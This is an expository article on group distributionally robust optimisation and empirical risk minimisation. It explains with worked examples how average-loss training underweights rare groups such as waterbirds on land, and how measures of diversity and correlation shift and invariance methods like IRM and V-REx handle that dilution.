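# Averaged Risk, Rare Examples and Group Distributionally Robust Optimisation

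## Risk, environments and groups

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a machine-learning model by minimising its loss on whichever predefined group of the data it handles worst. The usual method minimises the average loss over all training examples, which works well when the model will meet the same mix of cases in use as in training. The average is a poorer guide when some kinds of case are rare in training but common in use, because a model can fail on many of them and still have a low average loss in training.

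In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on waterbirds shown against a land background was 60.0%. Almost all the waterbirds in the training images had water behind them, and the network had learned to use the background as a cue.

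### Loss and risk

A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is on a single example. Classifiers commonly use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. Given a picture of a gull, a network that assigns 0.9 to "waterbird" has a loss of 0.11, and a network that assigns 0.1 has a loss of 2.30.

The risk of a model is its expected loss on some distribution of examples. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, write it as $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}[\ell(f(x),y)]$, where $f$ is the model, $x$ an input such as a photograph, $y$ its label, $\ell$ the loss and $P$ the distribution. Nobody can compute this quantity for bird photographs in general, because nobody has the distribution, only a sample from it. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) therefore looks for the model with the lowest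 average loss on the sample:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

The bird data have 4,795 training photographs, so each has a weight of 1/4,795. Only 56 show a waterbird on land, and together they have 1.2% of the weight. Training minimises the loss, whereas published results are mostly accuracies, the share of correct answers.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

A group is a named subset of the data on which someone tracks performance. The bird data has four groups, one for each combination of the label (waterbird or landbird) and an attribute, the background (water or land). The background is spuriously correlated with the label. The two match in most training examples, but the background does not determine the type of bird, so a gull pasted onto a bamboo forest is still a waterbird.

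The same thing happens outside bird photographs. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) describes an image-recognition model that failed on cows on a beach because it had learned to rely on backgrounds such as grass. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) give a medical example in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*. If a hospital's protocol prescribes certain investigations whenever staff suspect sepsis, a model can predict sepsis from those investigations instead of the underlying biology. It will then do worse at a hospital with a different protocol.

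The evidence that the bird classifier used the background is its errors by group, which Sagawa and colleagues give in their slides for the paper. The table below shows those errors with the training counts from *ExMap* (2024) and the test counts derived from *Out of Spuriousity* (2024).

| Group | Training images | Share of training | Error under ERM | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 0.4% | 2,255 |
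| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 5% | 642 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 21% | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 40% | 642 |

Changing the background raises the error on landbirds from 0.4% to 21% and on waterbirds from 5% to 40%. The type of bird stays the same within each comparison, so the background is the obvious explanation for the increase.

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, here 60.0%. That group need not be the smallest, but *Out of Spuriousity* observes that the smallest training group is generally also the one on which ERM does worst.

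The 97.3% is a weighted average. Sagawa and colleagues split the test images of each bird type evenly between land and water, then weighted the four group accuracies by the groups' shares of the training data. The figure therefore estimates accuracy on new photographs with the same skewed mix as the training set, rather than the share of test images classified correctly. The even split makes the accuracy estimate for waterbirds on land more precise. If the test set had copied the training proportions, it would have held about 68 of these images instead of 642, and the sampling error on an accuracy of 60% would have been about six percentage points instead of two.

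### Environments, and two averages under one name

An environment, which many authors call a "domain", is a source or condition of data collection, such as a hospital, a camera site or an image style. The bird data do not come divided into environments, but one can imagine that half the photographs came from a lakeside reserve and half from a forest. Both places would have waterbirds and landbirds on both backgrounds, in different proportions. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) writes the distribution of each environment $e$ as a mixture of group distributions, $P_e = \sum_g \pi_g^e Q_g$, where $Q_g$ is the distribution of group $g$ and $\pi_g^e$ is its share in that environment. The paper also notes that group information is usually harder to get than environment information. A hospital's name comes with its records, whereas somebody has to think of the attribute that defines the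 groups and then label the examples.

Once the data come from several environments, there are two natural ways of averaging. Suppose there are $E$ environments, with $n_e$ examples in environment $e$, $n$ examples in all, and an average loss of $R_e$ in each environment. The pooled average is

$$R_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_{e} \frac{n_e}{n} R_e$$

and the environment-averaged risk is

$$R_{\text{env}} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e} R_e.$$

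Ordinary ERM minimises the pooled average, which weights every example equally. Any subset of the data, such as an environment or group, therefore has a weight equal to its share of all examples. The environment-averaged risk gives each environment a weight of $1/E$, whatever its size.

The literature uses the name ERM for both the pooled average and the equal-weight average over environments, sometimes within one paragraph. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* describes an average over all training examples, and its formula matches, weighting each environment by the size of its dataset. Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, also describe an average over all training samples, but their formula gives every environment the weight $1/E$. *ERM++* (2023) gives the pooled formula, but its training procedure fills each batch with equal parts from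 every domain, so in effect the domains count equally. Rockenschaub and colleagues write the $1/E$ formula and state that it agrees with pooled training if all environments have the same number of examples, or if each example gets a weight inversely proportional to the relative size of its environment. *Understanding Domain Generalization* has the clearest usage, calling the equal-weight version "environment-balanced ERM". It seems best to keep plain "ERM" for the pooled average.

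The distinction matters when environments differ greatly in size. For example, one environment might have 9,900 examples and another 100, and a model might get 5% of the first and 80% of the second wrong. For simplicity, the loss here is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer.

- The pooled average is 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.0575.
- The environment-averaged risk is (0.05 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.425.

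Most people would prefer an alternative model with 6% errors in the large environment and 10% in the small one. Its pooled average is 0.0604, slightly worse than the original model's, so ERM favours the original. Its environment-averaged risk is 0.08, far better than the original's 0.425, so environment averaging favours the alternative. Under the pooled average, a one-point rise in the large environment's error cancels a 99-point fall in the small environment's, whereas under the environment-averaged risk it cancels only a one-point fall, because each of the small environment's 100 examples gets 99 times the weight of an example in the large environment.

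Real collections can be nearly this lopsided. Rockenschaub and colleagues assembled 311,400 intensive-care stays from four datasets. The American dataset eICU supplied 182,774 (59%), and the Dutch dataset AUMCdb supplied 20,636 (7%). If a model trained on all four, the pooled average would weight each dataset by its share of the stays, while the environment-averaged risk would give each 25%.

So an environment-averaged objective protects a small environment, but not a small group inside an environment. If the same 100 unusual examples are spread over two environments of 5,000, with 50 in each, their combined weight is 1% under either average. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) build their method on this observation in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*. They argue that comparing environments can show that a correlation is unstable, but that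 each environment's average still mostly reflects its common examples.

### The three standard test sets

Much of the evidence on group DRO comes from three datasets that Sagawa and colleagues either built or divided into groups. Researchers still use these datasets. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), for example, reports results on all three.

**Waterbirds** is an artificial dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by cutting birds out of photographs in the CUB dataset and pasting them onto scenes from the Places dataset. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls, puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. Water backgrounds show ocean or natural lakes, and land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In training, 95% of each bird type appears on the matching background. The researchers could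 make as many test images of the rare combinations as their supply of birds allowed, which is not possible with the two natural datasets.

Published counts for Waterbirds differ slightly. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* lists 3,486 landbirds on land and 1,069 waterbirds on water. Each count differs by twelve from the one given above, but the total is the same. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), the bird labels appear to be swapped, which makes waterbirds look like the majority. The smallest group has 56 images in every source.

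**CelebA** consists of photographs of celebrities' faces, 162,770 of them in the training set. The label is whether the hair is blond, and the attribute is gender. The training set has 71,629 women and 66,874 men without blond hair, 22,880 blond women, and 1,387 blond men. Since 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, a model can do well on average by treating a male face as evidence against blond hair. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, ERM reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group. The smallest group, blond men, has many more examples than the smallest group in Waterbirds, but it is a slightly smaller share of the training set (0.9%).

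Each example in **MultiNLI** is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model must predict whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). The crowdworkers who wrote the sentences tended to use negation in contradictions, so the attribute is whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Three labels and two attribute values give six groups, with 206,175 training examples in total.

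| Label | No negation word | Negation word |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 |
| Entailment | 67,376 | 1,521 |
| Neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 |

About 76% of the hypotheses with a negation word are contradictions, so such a word is a strong cue for contradiction. The smallest group, with 1,521 examples, is entailment with a negation word. ERM scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the worst group.

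A spurious correlation can mislead a model on a group that is not rare. Sagawa and colleagues introduce the problem using contradictions without a negation word in MultiNLI as their example of a group at risk. This group has 57,498 examples, 28% of the training set, so its difficulty cannot come from a small weight in the average. MultiNLI also has rare groups, and a low worst-group score alone is not enough to determine whether the cause is rarity or a spurious correlation.

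MultiNLI's official test set is accessible only through online leaderboards, which do not show accuracy by group, so Sagawa and colleagues pooled the public data and split them again, with 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. They made the test portion large so that it would contain more of the rare examples. Worst-group accuracy is still noisier than average accuracy. In a separate comparison with more tuning, the binomial standard deviation of ERM's worst-group accuracy was 1.9 points on Waterbirds and 3.7 on CelebA, against 0.2 for average accuracy on both.

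### The claim

With the group errors given earlier, the network's overall error on Waterbirds is 2.7% on fresh data with the training mix of groups and about 13% on the test mix. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land make up 5% of the training images, but they account for roughly 48% of the mistakes on fresh data with that mix. In the test mix, they make up half of the images and account for about 95% of the mistakes.

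The dataset's designers chose that test mix, and it is not a forecast of the cases a user of the classifier would meet. The calculation therefore shows what can happen, but not how often it does. The claim under examination is that rare hard cases can dominate a model's error after deployment while counting for little in its training objective.

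## What diversity shift means

The term "diversity shift" has a strict and a loose sense. In the strict sense, some features appear in only the training data or only the test data. In the loose sense, a kind of example that was rare in training is common in the test data. The difference matters in practice because a training method can give more weight to rare examples but not to missing ones.

### The definition in OoD-Bench

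Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) introduced the strict sense of diversity shift in *OoD-Bench*, while trying to explain why algorithms designed for new environments rarely did better than ERM. The definition compares a training distribution, with probability function $p$, and a test distribution, with probability function $q$. Two sets of underlying features produce each input. Causal features determine the label, and non-causal features affect only how the input looks. For example, an aeroplane's colour and position are non-causal, because it has the same label whatever its colour and whether it is parked or flying. The definition assumes that each label is equally common in training and test, and that the same rule assigns labels in both.

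Ye and colleagues then split the set of non-causal features, $\mathcal{Z}_2$, according to whether a feature value $z$ occurs in both distributions:

$$\mathcal{S} = \{z \in \mathcal{Z}_2 : p(z)\,q(z) = 0\}, \qquad \mathcal{T} = \{z \in \mathcal{Z}_2 : p(z)\,q(z) \neq 0\}$$

Here $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ are the densities of $z$ in training and test. Their product is zero when either density is zero, so $\mathcal{S}$ holds the features found in only one of the two distributions, and $\mathcal{T}$ holds the features found in both. Diversity shift is half the integrated difference in density over $\mathcal{S}$:

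$$D_{\text{div}}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz$$

Correlation shift is an integral over $\mathcal{T}$ of the change in label probabilities:

$$D_{\text{cor}}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y} |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz$$

The sum runs over the labels $y$, and $p(y \mid z)$ is the probability of label $y$ among training examples with feature $z$. The square root limits the contribution of features that hardly occur in either distribution. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas would also work.

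On $\mathcal{S}$ one density is always zero, so $D_{\text{div}}$ is the average of the share of training data with features missing from the test data and the share of test data with features missing from the training data. A feature that disappears at test time therefore counts as much as a new one. If half of the training images are sketches and all of the test images are photographs, $D_{\text{div}}$ is 0.25, even though the test images contain no new features.

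Waterbirds has no diversity shift at all if the background is the only non-causal feature and takes two values, water and land, because both values occur in training and test. Its correlation shift is considerable. Waterbirds make up 85% of the training images with a water background and 1.6% of those with a land background, whereas in the test set they make up 22% of each. Water backgrounds account for 26% of the training images and 50% of the test images. With sums in place of integrals,

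$$D_{\text{cor}} = \sqrt{0.259 \times 0.5} \times 0.630 + \sqrt{0.741 \times 0.5} \times 0.206 \approx 0.35.$$

The factor of one half has gone because, with two labels, the sum counts each change in probability twice.

### Estimating the two shifts

For real photographs, nobody has the densities or a list of the non-causal features. Ye and colleagues therefore estimate both shifts from samples:

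1. They take equally large samples from training and test and train a network to guess which of the two an example came from. One part of the network turns the input into a short vector of features, and another part guesses from that vector and the label. The label is necessary because a correlation can reverse while each feature stays equally common, in which case only the pairing of feature and label differs.
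2. They estimate the density of the feature vectors in each sample with kernel density estimation, which puts a small bell curve on every data point and adds the curves up.
3. They assign a feature value to $\mathcal{S}$ if the product of the two estimated densities is close to zero, and otherwise to $\mathcal{T}$.
4. They approximate the integrals by drawing random feature values and averaging the integrand, with a correction for how likely each value was to come up. To get $p(y \mid z)$, they estimate a separate density for each label and apply Bayes' theorem.

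The network may also learn causal features, but these should add almost nothing to either total, since they occur in both samples and have the same relation to the label in both.

Ye and colleagues checked the method on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The label is whether the digit is 0–4 or 5–9, and a parameter $\rho$ controls how colour correlates with the label. They kept $\rho$ at 0.1 in training and varied it in the test data. In a final run, they left $\rho$ at 0.1 and made the test digits blue, a colour unrelated to the label. The last column below shows the formula's value, assuming that $\rho$ is the probability that colour and label disagree and that the two colours are equally common.

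| Test data | Estimated diversity shift | Estimated correlation shift | Correlation shift by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ = 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| $\rho$ = 0.7 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| $\rho$ = 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.4 |
| $\rho$ = 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| $\rho$ = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| $\rho$ = 0.1, blue digits | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0 |

The estimates clearly separate the two kinds of shift and rank the runs correctly, though the correlation estimates are 10% to 20% too low. An older measure, the Non-i.i.d. Index, rose from 0.39 with no shift to 1.40 at $\rho$ = 0.9 and 10.76 with blue digits. It detected both changes but, as a single number, could not show which kind of shift had occurred.

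The blue digits also show that, in practice, a feature is "absent" if it is so improbable that no realistic training sample would contain it, which is a far stricter condition than being rare. Ye and colleagues drew the intensity of blue from bell curves cut off at 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, centred on 0 in training and on 1 in the test data. Both curves give every intensity some positive density, so the diversity shift is zero if the definition is applied literally. The estimate is 0.93 because the procedure counts a density close to zero as zero.

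A low correlation shift can also be misleading when the diversity shift is high. In another run, Ye and colleagues held $\rho$ at 0.1 in the training data and 0.9 in the test data while changing the amount of blue in each. The estimated correlation shift fell as the two ranges of blue moved apart, because the formula compares label probabilities only for features that occur in both distributions, and the overlap was shrinking.

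Most of the measured datasets have mainly one kind of shift. PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, has an estimated diversity shift of 0.81 and a correlation shift of 0.00. A version of CelebA has estimates of 0.02 and 0.29, respectively. Some estimates are very noisy. The diversity shift for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals, was estimated at 1.07 with a standard error of 0.80, although the true value cannot exceed 1.

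### The loose sense

Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) use the term in both senses in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Total Variation Invariant Risk Minimization*. Their introduction follows OoD-Bench and describes diversity shift as new variation in the test data that is absent from training. When they describe their method, they use the term for tail, rare or hard samples that dominate the error. The revised version, *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*, refers to underrepresented variation, which is again the loose sense because such variation is still present in training.

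The argument for the method depends on this change of meaning, which is easy to miss. Wang and colleagues give more weight to training examples with high losses. That is a sensible response to rare examples, but the introduction's definition describes examples that are absent from the training data, so reweighting can't affect them. The loose sense also treats "rare" and "hard" as interchangeable, although a rare kind of example can be easy, and a common kind, such as contradictions without a negation word in MultiNLI, may be hard.

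Wang and colleagues claim that averaging within each environment dilutes minority modes and hard examples. They cite OoD-Bench and *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), but neither paper appears to test this claim.

OoD-Bench compares the accuracy of 16 algorithms, including ERM, on seven datasets and finds that none consistently beats ERM on both kinds of shift. The comparison does not vary how rare a kind of example is within an environment or report errors on the rare examples separately. The paper comes closest to addressing rarity when it mentions a concurrent study that treats "low-data drift" as a separate category from spurious correlation and unseen data.

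Zhang and colleagues study invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a family of methods that look for a representation of the data on which one predictor is optimal in every environment. Their paper supports the premise about averages. The objective of the standard version, IRMv1, adds up each environment's loss and a penalty computed from that loss, so a rare example inside an environment contributes only a small share of both terms. But their experiments address other questions. Smaller training batches raised average accuracy by one to three points on two coloured datasets, and the ranking of three methods on Colored MNIST reversed depending on the test environment.

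Zhang and colleagues come closer in one experiment, where they made the training environments of Colored MNIST unbalanced in class, digit or colour. The average accuracy of IRMv1 fell from 68.3% to between 64.9% and 66.1%. The drop is consistent with IRMv1 neglecting the scarce digits or colours, but they report only the average accuracy and the gap between the best and worst test environments, so the result does not show which examples the model got wrong. An ordinary ERM model trained on uncoloured digits also lost between 1.1 and 3.1 points, at least half of IRMv1's loss in each case. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from the imbalance itself, whatever the training objective.

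The dilution claim may well be right, and the arithmetic of weights clearly holds for a plain average, but the claim needs better evidence than these two citations.

### Subpopulation shift and three hard cases

The change that the loose sense describes is better called a subpopulation shift, which is a change in the proportions of groups that are all present in training. In the mixture formula for environments, the shares $\pi_g$ change and each group's distribution $Q_g$ stays the same.

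Subpopulation shift does not correspond to either OoD-Bench measure, as three cases show. To keep the numbers simple, suppose there are two equally common labels, style is unrelated to the label, and, in the first row, all test images have the new style.

| Case | Diversity shift (strict) | Correlation shift | Subpopulation shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A style never seen in training | 1 | 0 | No |
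| A style with 2% of training and 40% of test images | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| A background that matches the label in 95% of training and 5% of test images | 0 | 0.9 | Yes |

Testing on an unseen style is a clear case of strict diversity shift. A model trained on photographs, art and cartoons and then tested on sketches has had no sketches to learn from. Giving more weight to the cartoons might lead it to rely on outlines, which might help with sketches, but the training loss doesn't measure whether it does.

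A style that goes from 2% of the training images to 40% of the test images is a diversity shift in the loose sense, but it doesn't add to the measured diversity shift, because it occurs in both distributions. It doesn't add to the correlation shift either, because its relation to the label is the same in both. A model that does badly on this style could still see its overall error rise steeply. If it gets 50% of the style's images wrong and 5% of all others, its error goes from 5.9% to 23%. Reweighting can correct the change in proportions directly. Weights of 20 for the rare style (0.40/0.02) and about 0.61 for everything else (0.60/0.98) give the training data the same mix as the test data. But reweighting adds no new images, so with 10,000 training images, 40% of the weight would rest on the same 200.

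The reversed background is a correlation shift and also a subpopulation shift, if the groups are combinations of label and background. If the two backgrounds are equally common, each mismatched combination grows from 2.5% of the training images to 47.5% of the test images, and a weight of 19 would make up the difference. Ye and colleagues built a dataset much like this from NICO, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles in various settings. Animals on snow are 30 of its 3,280 training images (0.9%) and 90 of its 400 test images (22.5%). OoD-Bench places the dataset among those dominated by correlation shift, although a reader using the loose sense of diversity shift would classify it as diversity shift because a rare kind of example has become common.

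Reweighting may not help even when the strict diversity shift is zero. Suppose every waterbird in the training set appears on water and every landbird on land. Both backgrounds occur in training, so the diversity shift is zero if both also occur in the test data. But the training set has no examples of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. A weighted training loss has the form $\sum_i w_i\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i)$, where $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$, so a combination with no examples contributes nothing whatever the weights are. Reweighting, including giving more weight to the worst group, can change a mode's contribution to the loss only if the training set has examples of that mode.

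## How averaging dilutes rare and hard examples

A mode that is present in the training data can still have too little weight to affect which model training selects. The argument that this leads to errors after deployment has three premises:

1. An average loss weights each mode by its share of the training data.
2. The available models involve a trade-off, so a lower loss on one mode means a higher loss on another.
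3. The rare mode has a larger share after deployment than in training.

Even if all three premises are true, whether the average selects a bad model depends on the numbers.

### A worked example

Suppose two environments are the same size, and each has 95% common cases and 5% rare cases. Training can produce either model A, which does very well on common cases and badly on rare ones, or model B, which does fairly well on both. For now, assume each model has the same losses on new cases as on training cases.

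| | Loss on common cases | Loss on rare cases | Average with 5% rare | Average with 40% rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.195 | 0.86 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.210 | 0.28 |

Suppose 95% of training cases are common and 5% are rare. Model A has an average loss of 0.1 on common cases and 2.0 on rare ones, while model B has 0.2 and 0.4. If these are cross-entropy losses, A assigns the correct label a probability of about 0.90 on a common case and 0.14 on a rare one, compared with 0.82 and 0.67 for B. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) selects A because its overall average loss is 0.195 (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2.0), slightly less than B's 0.210 (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.4). If 40% of cases are rare after deployment, A's average loss is 0.86, about three times B's 0.28.

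The rare cases are 5% of the data but contribute more than half of A's average loss (0.100 out of 0.195). Moving from A to B would still raise the average loss, because it would reduce the rare cases' contribution by only 0.080 and increase the common cases' contribution by 0.095.

The choice changes at a particular share of rare cases. If that share is $s$, the average losses are

$$R_A(s) = 0.1(1-s) + 2.0s = 0.1 + 1.9s, \qquad R_B(s) = 0.2(1-s) + 0.4s = 0.2 + 0.2s.$$

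A and B have the same average risk when $1.7s = 0.1$, where $s$ is the share of rare cases, so $s \approx 5.9\%$. More generally, if A is better by $c$ on a common case and B is better by $g$ on a rare case, the threshold is $s^* = c/(c+g)$. Here $c$ is 0.1 and $g$ is 1.6.

The same threshold determines which model is better after deployment. A is therefore the wrong choice only if the rare share is below 5.9% in training and above that in use. If the share rises from 5% in training to 5.5% in use, A is still better. At 6%, B is better by only 0.002, and at 40% by 0.58.

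Cross-entropy somewhat limits how badly the selected model can do, because confident mistakes have high losses. With 5% rare cases, ERM would switch to B if A's loss on them exceeded 2.3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.10 for the correct label. With 1% rare cases, ERM would not switch until A's loss on them reached 10.3, or a probability of about 1 in 30,000.

The example compares the models by the loss that training minimises, and comparing them by accuracy can lead to a different choice. If there are two labels and every case in a mode has the same loss, A gets all the rare cases wrong and B gets every case right. A then scores 95% on the training mix and B scores 100%, so someone choosing between the finished models by accuracy would pick B.

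### Why comparing environments does not help here

Several methods compare the losses in different environments as well as averaging them. Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx), which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* introduced, adds a penalty on the variance of the environments' risks:

$$\sum_{e=1}^{E} R_e + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_E)$$

$\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A model relying on a spurious feature should do better in some environments than in others. In one version of Colored MNIST, for example, green digits have an 80% chance of being 5–9 in one training environment, a 90% chance in the other and a 10% chance in the test data. ERM reached 17.1% accuracy on the test data and V-REx 68.7%. But the gain seems to depend heavily on the settings. On a different Colored MNIST benchmark, where the researchers chose settings using only data from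 the training environments, V-REx scored 52.1% and ERM 52.0%.

In the worked example, each model has the same risk in both environments, so the variance is zero for both. The V-REx objective is therefore 0.39 for A and 0.42 for B for any $\beta$, and V-REx selects A. Minimising the maximum risk over environments also selects A, since the maximum is 0.195 for A and 0.210 for B.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) helps to explain why the maximum does no better. It proves that, under certain regularity conditions, a model that minimises the maximum risk over environments is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' risks. When rare cases make up 5% of both environments, every such average gives them 5% of the weight.

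Identical environments are an unfair test of these methods, though. Arjovsky and colleagues require training environments to be diverse and point out that two random subsets of one dataset are not, because they follow the same distribution. The result changes if the rare share differs between environments:

| Rare share in the two environments | Lowest average | Lowest maximum | Lowest V-REx objective |
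|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | A | A | A for every $\beta$ |
| 2% and 5% | A | A | B if $\beta$ exceeds about 101 |
| 2% and 8% | A | B | B if $\beta$ exceeds about 9.3 |

The maximum selects B only if at least one environment has a rare share above 5.9%. V-REx can select B even if the rare share is below 5.9% in both environments, because A's risk changes much more than B's when the rare share changes. The variance of a model's risk is the variance of the rare share multiplied by the square of the gap between its losses on rare and common cases. That gap is 1.9 for A and 0.2 for B.

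*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* also describes a minimax version, MM-REx, that makes extrapolation more explicit. It minimises the worst-case weighted sum of the environments' risks, where the weights add up to one but may be negative, down to a chosen limit. With rare shares of 2% and 8%, weights of −5.33 and 6.33 correspond to a mixture with 40% rare cases. The weighted risks are then 0.86 for A and 0.28 for B, which equal their losses after deployment. If both environments have 5% rare cases, no weights can produce this mixture.

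These comparisons are therefore useful because the environments differ, and more data of the same kind does not replace that variation. A simulation in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) supports this for the related problem of finding which variables have a stable relation to the outcome. Adding environments improved the paper's method but helped a regression on the pooled data only a little. In some settings, however, the method also worked with identical environments, given enough data.

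Environments can also differ in something other than the proportion of rare examples. Two hospitals might use different scanners but see the same proportion of patients with a rare disease. Comparing them could then reveal that a model depends on the scanner, but not whether it fails on the disease. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly notes that if groups are too coarse, the worst-group loss can hide failures inside a group. In the worked example, treating the common and rare cases as two groups would give worst-group losses of 2.0 for A and 0.4 for B, which clearly favours B, but someone would first have to identify the rare cases.

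### Invariance penalties and average gradients

Unlike V-REx, IRM does not push the environments' risks to be equal. Arjovsky and colleagues split the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. They then minimise the total risk over environments subject to a constraint:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R_e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e$$

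The constraint says that, given the features, no other classifier would do better in any single environment.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* gives an example in which a variable $X_1$ causes the outcome $Y$, which causes $X_2$. The noise in $X_1$ and $Y$ has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A regression on both variables gives $X_2$ a coefficient of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, so no single regression is optimal in both. A regression on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in each. The paper's method, IRM, therefore drops $X_2$, even though including $X_2$ improves predictions in both training environments.

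The constraint is difficult to optimise, because checking it means solving a separate minimisation for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1, in which $\Phi$ produces the prediction itself and $w$ is a single number that multiplies it:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \left[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w} R_e(w \cdot \Phi)\big|_{w=1} \right\|^2 \right]$$

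The multiplier stays at 1 throughout training. The gradient measures how an environment's risk would change if the multiplier moved slightly away from 1. If the gradient is positive, scaling the predictions down slightly would reduce the risk, and if it is negative, scaling them up slightly would. A non-zero gradient therefore means the present scale is not optimal for that environment, and $\lambda$ determines how heavily training penalises this.

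Because $R_e$ is an average over examples, its gradient is also an average over examples, and opposite gradients can cancel. Suppose 95% of the cases in an environment have a gradient of +0.05 and 5% have a gradient of −0.95. The average is

$$0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times (-0.95) = 0.$$

The penalty is then zero, even though a change of scale would help every case in one direction or the other.

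A regression model with squared-error loss produces these gradients if it predicts 1 for every case when the correct value is 0.975 for common cases and 1.475 for rare ones. The gradient with respect to the prediction $f$ is $2(f-y)$, where $y$ is the correct value, which gives +0.05 for common cases and −0.95 for rare ones. Predicting 1 minimises the average squared error among constant predictions because 1 is the average of the correct values over all cases. Yet the loss on a rare case is 361 times the loss on a common one.

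When environments are identical, IRM adds nothing to ERM, because a model with the lowest average risk already satisfies the IRM constraint. If another classifier had lower risk in one environment, it would have lower risk in all of them, and the model would not have had the lowest average.

If one environment has 2% rare cases and another has 8%, the average gradients in the regression example are +0.03 and −0.03, so the IRM penalty is no longer zero. But each average still combines the two modes, so it is much smaller than the gradient on a rare case. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) describes IRM as underspecified because training includes only some of the possible environments and only finitely many examples from each. Both limitations affect rare modes, because a small sample gives a poor estimate of how their share or losses vary.

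Total-variation IRM changes the form of the penalty. Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, show that under certain conditions the IRMv1 penalty is a kind of total variation, a measure of how much a function changes over its domain. IRMv1 uses squared gradients. Lai and Wang propose absolute gradients instead, because in image processing this form of total variation removes noise while preserving sharp edges. Their objective is

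$$\min_{\Phi}\; \mathbb{E}_w[R(w \circ \Phi)] + \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_w\left[|\nabla_w R(w \circ \Phi)|\right]\right)^2.$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}_w$ effectively averages over environments, because the classifier $w$ depends on the environment in their framework. Wang and colleagues use a similar penalty, the absolute gradient averaged over environments, without the outer square.

Neither change prevents the cancellation. The absolute value applies after each environment's gradient is averaged over its examples, so the penalty in the regression example is still zero. Taking the absolute value of each example's gradient before averaging would give 0.095, but that would be a different penalty, and it would also respond to ordinary noise in individual examples.

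Lai and Wang have another version for data without environment labels, which may be more useful against dilution. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes how it uses auxiliary information about each example, such as a date or location, to divide the data into environments. The method looks for the division that makes the penalty largest, and trains the model against that division. This could separate rare cases from common ones, so that their gradients no longer cancel, but only if the auxiliary information distinguishes them.

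Invariance may also be the wrong remedy for a more basic reason. When a rare mode becomes common, the mix of inputs changes, but the correct answer for each input can stay the same. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* notes that in this case the whole input already has a stable relation to the label, so IRM should not be expected to improve on ERM. It also states that IRM, like ERM, divides a model's capacity between kinds of input according to their frequency.

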